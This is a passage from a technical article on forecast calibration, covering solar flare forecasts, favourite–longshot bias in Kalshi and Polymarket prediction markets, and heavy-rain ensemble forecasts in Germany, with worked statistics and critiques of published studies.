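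|---|---|---|---|---|
| After more than 30 days without one | 1% or 2% | 5,745 | 10 | 0.17% |
| | 5% or more | 1,313 | 56 | 4.3% |
| One to three days after one | 1% or 2% | 39 | 1 | 2.6% |
| | 5% or more | 726 | 150 | 20.7% |
| All | 1% or 2% | about 6,550 | about 18 | about 0.3% |
| | 5% or more | about 3,300 | about 236 | about 7% |

The lowest forecasts were much too high. On the 5,745 days in the first row, they imply at least 57 flares, but only 10 happened, a shortfall of more than six standard errors. This may be because the lowest forecast the center is permitted to give is 1%, even when the Sun is quiet. On a diagram 10 centimetres wide, the point would be less than a millimetre below the diagonal.

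The errors in the high forecasts are easier to see, but the evidence for them is weaker. At a threshold of 50%, the published scores imply about 50 yes forecasts, about 20 of which were followed by flares. If all of those forecasts had been exactly 50%, the shortfall would be less than two standard errors. Flares also cluster in time, so the days aren't independent. The high forecasts would mostly determine the slope of a weighted line through the 15 points, as they did for forecaster A, and the line would hide the error in the 1% and 2% forecasts, which make up two thirds of the days.

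The Brier score does not help much here either. Always forecasting "no flare" would score 0.026, and always forecasting the base rate would score 0.0252. The center's published score is 0.02, rounded to two decimals, so its skill relative to the base rate could be anything from under 1% to 40%.

Camporeale and Berger conclude that the center does no better than simple methods such as persistence, which forecasts for tomorrow whatever happened today. They base this mainly on yes/no scores at a threshold of 50%, where the center detected 8% of X-class days and persistence detected 21%. But a calibrated forecaster of a rare event will rarely forecast 50% or more. Forecaster A never does, so it would detect nothing at that threshold. On the Brier score, persistence gets 0.04, which is worse than always forecasting "no flare".

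### A best threshold of 5%

Camporeale and Berger then looked for the threshold that maximises the true skill statistic (TSS), which is the share of event days with a yes forecast (the hit rate) minus the share of non-event days with a yes forecast (the false-alarm rate). The best threshold for X-class flares was 5% at every lead time. They say that a well-calibrated model would typically have its best threshold near 50%, and infer that the center's forecasts are "systematically under-confident". This contradicts their own diagram, in which the forecasts are too high.

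The inference fails because the best threshold for a calibrated forecaster is the base rate. Suppose the forecaster gives probability p to n of the N cases. If the forecasts are calibrated, np of these are events and n(1 − p) are not. Lowering the threshold far enough to turn this group from no to yes raises the hit rate by np/(Nō) and the false-alarm rate by n(1 − p)/(N(1 − ō)). The change in TSS is

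(n/N) [p/ō − (1 − p)/(1 − ō)] = (n/N) (p − ō) / (ō(1 − ō))

This is positive if p is above the base rate and negative if p is below it. TSS is therefore highest when the forecast is yes for every group above the base rate and no for every group below it.

The base rate of X-class flares is 2.6%, and the permitted forecasts around it are 2% and 5%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster limited to those values would have a best threshold of 5%, so a best threshold of 5% is not evidence of underconfidence. For M-class flares, with a base rate of 20.6%, the best thresholds were 20%, 20% and 15%, also close to the base rate. Camporeale and Berger thought that one of their comparison models, a logistic regression, looked better calibrated because its thresholds were more moderate, but its thresholds for X-class flares were 2% to 3%, lower than the center's.

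A 50% threshold maximizes a different measure, the share of correct yes/no forecasts. A yes for a group with probability p is correct in a share p of the cases, so it is correct more often than a no only if p is above one half. TSS gives events and non-events equal total weight, however few events there are. For an event like A's, one missed event lowers TSS as much as 148 false alarms.

Kubo (2019), in *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?*, had already proved the result using probability densities and tested it on ten published solar flare models. The best threshold was within 5 percentage points of the base rate in the six models with fairly good reliability diagrams, and 15 to 39 points away in the other four. One of Kubo's simulated forecasters has a best threshold near 50% for an event with a 10% base rate. It would look well calibrated by Camporeale and Berger's criterion,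 but its points are well off the diagonal.

Kubo also showed that the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Forecasters A, B and C all meet it, although only A is calibrated. For all three, TSS is highest, at 0.69, when the lowest bin is treated as a no and the other four as a yes. The base rate of 0.67% lies between the two lowest forecasts in every case, which are 0.1% and 1% for A, 0.2% and 2% for B, and 0.01% and 1% for C.

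A low threshold also produces many false alarms, which are not evidence of miscalibration. At a 5% threshold, about 93% of the center's yes forecasts for X-class flares were wrong. For a calibrated forecaster, the share of wrong yes forecasts is one minus their mean probability, so yes forecasts averaging 7% should be wrong 93% of the time.

The same applies to the days just after an X-class flare. Camporeale and Berger criticise the forecasts because 576 of the 614 quiet days in this group were forecast as yes. But flares occurred on a fifth of the days in the group, so a calibrated forecaster would have given most of them a flare probability above 5%. A threshold near 20% would suit these days better.

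### Contracts priced at a few cents

On a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so traders often read a price of 5 cents as a probability of 5%. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) tested this reading with 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events up to April 2025 from Kalshi, a US exchange. They recorded prices at the close and at daily intervals up to ten days before, and plotted the share of contracts that won at each whole-cent price. Plotting each price separately avoids the midpoint error that may have distorted the Polymarket analysis described earlier.

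Win rates rise with price and are close to the diagonal overall, but they are below it at low prices and above it at high prices. Economists call this pattern favourite–longshot bias, because buyers pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time, which loses its buyers 40% before fees, and a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time, which earns 3.1%. On the diagram, the two contracts are a similar distance from the diagonal, at 2 and 3 percentage points.

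In the actual data, contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average. Fees explain little of this, because only the trader who accepted an offer paid one, and it was about 7% of the price for the cheapest contracts. Two thirds of all prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, so the ends of the diagram matter more than the middle.

Bürgi and colleagues also ran a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression of profit (outcome minus price) on price. Adding the price back to the profit gives the ordinary regression line of outcome on forecast, which has a slope of 1.034 and an intercept of −1.74 percentage points. The last column below is calculated from their lines.

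| Contracts | Slope | Intercept (points) | Win rate on the line at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.034 | −1.74 | 3.4% |
| Economics | 1.034 | −0.98 | 4.2% |
| Climate and weather | 1.031 | −1.00 | 4.2% |
| Financials | 1.032 | −1.43 | 3.7% |
| Politics | 1.022 | −1.91 | 3.2% |
| Crypto | 1.058 | −1.94 | 3.3% |
| Other | 1.053 | −2.39 | 2.9% |
| Entertainment | 1.020 | −2.81 | 2.3% |

The joint test of slope and intercept rejects calibration for every category, even though every slope is within 6% of 1. Entertainment has the slope closest to 1 but the worst result at 5 cents, where fewer than half as many contracts win as the price implies. The regression line also gives 1-cent contracts an impossible win rate of −0.7%.

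Evidence from Polymarket is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades, about 100 million of which were purchases below 10 cents in markets that had resolved. The result for those purchases depends on how they are weighted.

| Weighting | Return (95% interval) | Win rate minus price (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases pooled | −19.4% (−47.0 to 8.3) | −0.23 |
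| Each contract equal | −6.3% (−8.4 to −4.2) | +0.24 |
| Each event equal | +4.1% (1.3 to 6.9) | +0.20 |

In the pooled row, dividing the error per contract bought by the return per dollar gives an average price of about 1.2 cents, which implies a win rate of just under 1%. Buyers lost a fifth of their money, yet on a diagram 10 centimetres wide the point would be about a quarter of a millimetre below the diagonal.

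In the second row, the contracts won slightly more often than their prices implied, but their average return was negative. For example, if one contract costs 1 cent and never wins, and another costs 9 cents and wins 11% of the time, the average error is +0.5 points. The returns are −100% and +22%, which average −39%.

Weighting by event reverses the sign because one event, such as an election, can have dozens of contracts, and events with many contracts tended to have lower returns. The pooled interval is wide because much of the money is on a small number of events, so even 100 million purchases provide little independent evidence. Results also differ by subject. Pooled purchases of cheap political contracts lost 46% (interval 24% to 68%), while the interval for sports runs from a 75% loss to a 111% gain. Cheap weather contracts gained 25% when pooled but lost 25% when each contract had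 equal weight.

### Subject and time to resolution

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measures how calibration changes with a contract's subject and the time left before it closes, using 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. The table shows logistic recalibration slopes for some of the time ranges on Kalshi.

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 3–6 hours | 12–24 hours | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
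|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, so unlikely outcomes cost too much. If the intercept were zero, a 5-cent political contract a few days before closing would win about 0.5% of the time, and a 5-cent weather contract in its last hour would win about 12% of the time. The real intercepts may differ from zero, and Le warns that any price correction must include them.

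Le used only prices from 5 to 95 cents, because a one-cent change near 0 or 100 cents has a very large effect on the log-odds. This range excludes the cheapest contracts, where Bürgi and colleagues found heavy losses, so a slope near 1 in this table doesn't conflict with their result.

Politics stands out on expected calibration error, which doesn't require a fitted curve. Its error is 11.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 to 2.2 for the other subjects. Political prices were also too close to 50% on Polymarket. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because trades on the same event share an outcome. Allowing for this made the standard errors of the slopes about 50 times larger. Le estimates that about half of the variation between slopes across subjects, times and trade sizes is noise.

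A pooled slope can also hide opposite errors. Political contracts one to three hours from closing had a slope of 0.93, which looks like good calibration. Within that group, the slope was 1.81 for contracts on the Electoral College and −0.14 for those on the Biden administration, though the Biden contracts made up under 4% of the trades. Contracts on the Trump administration made up 63% of the trades and had a slope of 1.08.

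Weather prices on Polymarket follow a similar pattern to those on Kalshi. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) reports that buyers of contracts on daily maximum temperatures overpaid for unlikely outcomes mainly when settlement was far off. From 1 to 12 hours before settlement, they overpaid for likely outcomes instead, by nearly ten times as much. This fits Le's weather slopes, which are above 1 at long range and below 1 near the close.

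Reliability diagrams look worst for the last minutes of sports contracts. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) plots 23 million Kalshi trades on American basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. Between 30 minutes and four hours before the end, the ice hockey curves are almost exactly on the diagonal. In the last ten minutes they look like a step, with contracts at 10 to 40 cents almost never winning. The logistic slopes for those minutes were 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball and 4.56 for ice hockey, but a smooth logistic curve cannot reproduce the step.

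Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions pay too much to insure themselves, but part of the pattern may come from measuring time backwards from the end of the game. If an ice hockey team equalises late, the game goes to overtime, and trades made just before the goal are no longer in the last ten minutes. The trades that remain come mostly from games in which the trailing team didn't recover, so contracts on that team would seem overpriced even if the prices had been right at the time. The same could happen in any study that groups forecasts by time to resolution, if the event affects when the contract closes.

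### Heavy rain in Germany

In *Radar Maxima*, Hess (2025) found errors in heavy-rain forecasts that went in opposite directions and almost cancelled. Hess works at the German weather service, which runs a 20-member ensemble. The test covered 399 stations in 2024 and defined heavy rain as more than 5 millimetres in an hour. A rain gauge records such an event about once a month, so the chance in a typical hour is around 0.1%.

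Hess compared two products that forecast heavy rain three hours ahead. The first was the raw share of ensemble members with heavy rain at the station. The second, Radar Maxima, used statistical correction to forecast heavy rain in the area within 40 kilometres. Raw forecasts above 5% were far too high, and their points barely rose above the no-skill line. Corrected forecasts above 5% were also too high, but by less. Both products had a mean forecast almost equal to the base rate, and so an overall O/E ratio close to 1, because the many very small forecasts were too low and balanced the excess at the top.

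A 20-member ensemble cannot give a probability between 0% and 5%, so the raw forecasts that were too low must be mostly forecasts of exactly zero, where heavy rain fell although no member predicted it. A diagram with logarithmic axes would leave these misses out.

To see what a fitted line shows for such a pattern, suppose a forecaster in the invented data matches A except that it gives 0% instead of 0.1% to the lowest bin and 80% instead of 40% to the highest. The forecasts imply 80 too few events in the lowest bin and 80 too many in the highest, so the forecast total is exactly 670 and the overall O/E ratio is 1. The weighted line has a slope of 0.62, an intercept of 0.26% and an R-squared of 0.89. It shows that the high forecasts are too high, but at a forecast of zero it gives 2.6 times the true frequency, and at 5%, where the forecasts were exactly right, it gives only 3.3%.

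Hess also plotted a third product, the chance of heavy rain somewhere in a box 22 kilometres wide, against what single gauges recorded. The forecasts were far too high. Hess attributes this to the comparison, because rain often falls in the box without reaching the gauge. The diagram therefore gives little information about how well calibrated the forecasts were for heavy rain somewhere in the box.

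Hess did not test the higher rain thresholds in the same way, because a year of data contains too few events. A station records more than 25 millimetres of rain in an hour only about once in four years. The 40-kilometre circles also overlap, and each contains five stations on average, so one storm can be counted several times. The bars therefore have to be computed with block resampling.

Hess measured the sharpness of the forecasts as their standard deviation divided by that of the outcomes. The corrected product scored 60% to 80%, and the raw product scored from just under 60% down to 30%. On its own, this measure favours forecasts that are too high. A scores 33% and B scores 65%.

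Forecasters who tried Radar Maxima in 2023 and 2024 criticised it for sometimes lowering the probabilities too much compared with uncorrected products. Hess points out that they were focusing on days with extreme weather, when a high forecast always looks better. Judged only on cases where the event happened, B would also look better than A, because its mean forecast was 22.6% and A's was 11.3%.
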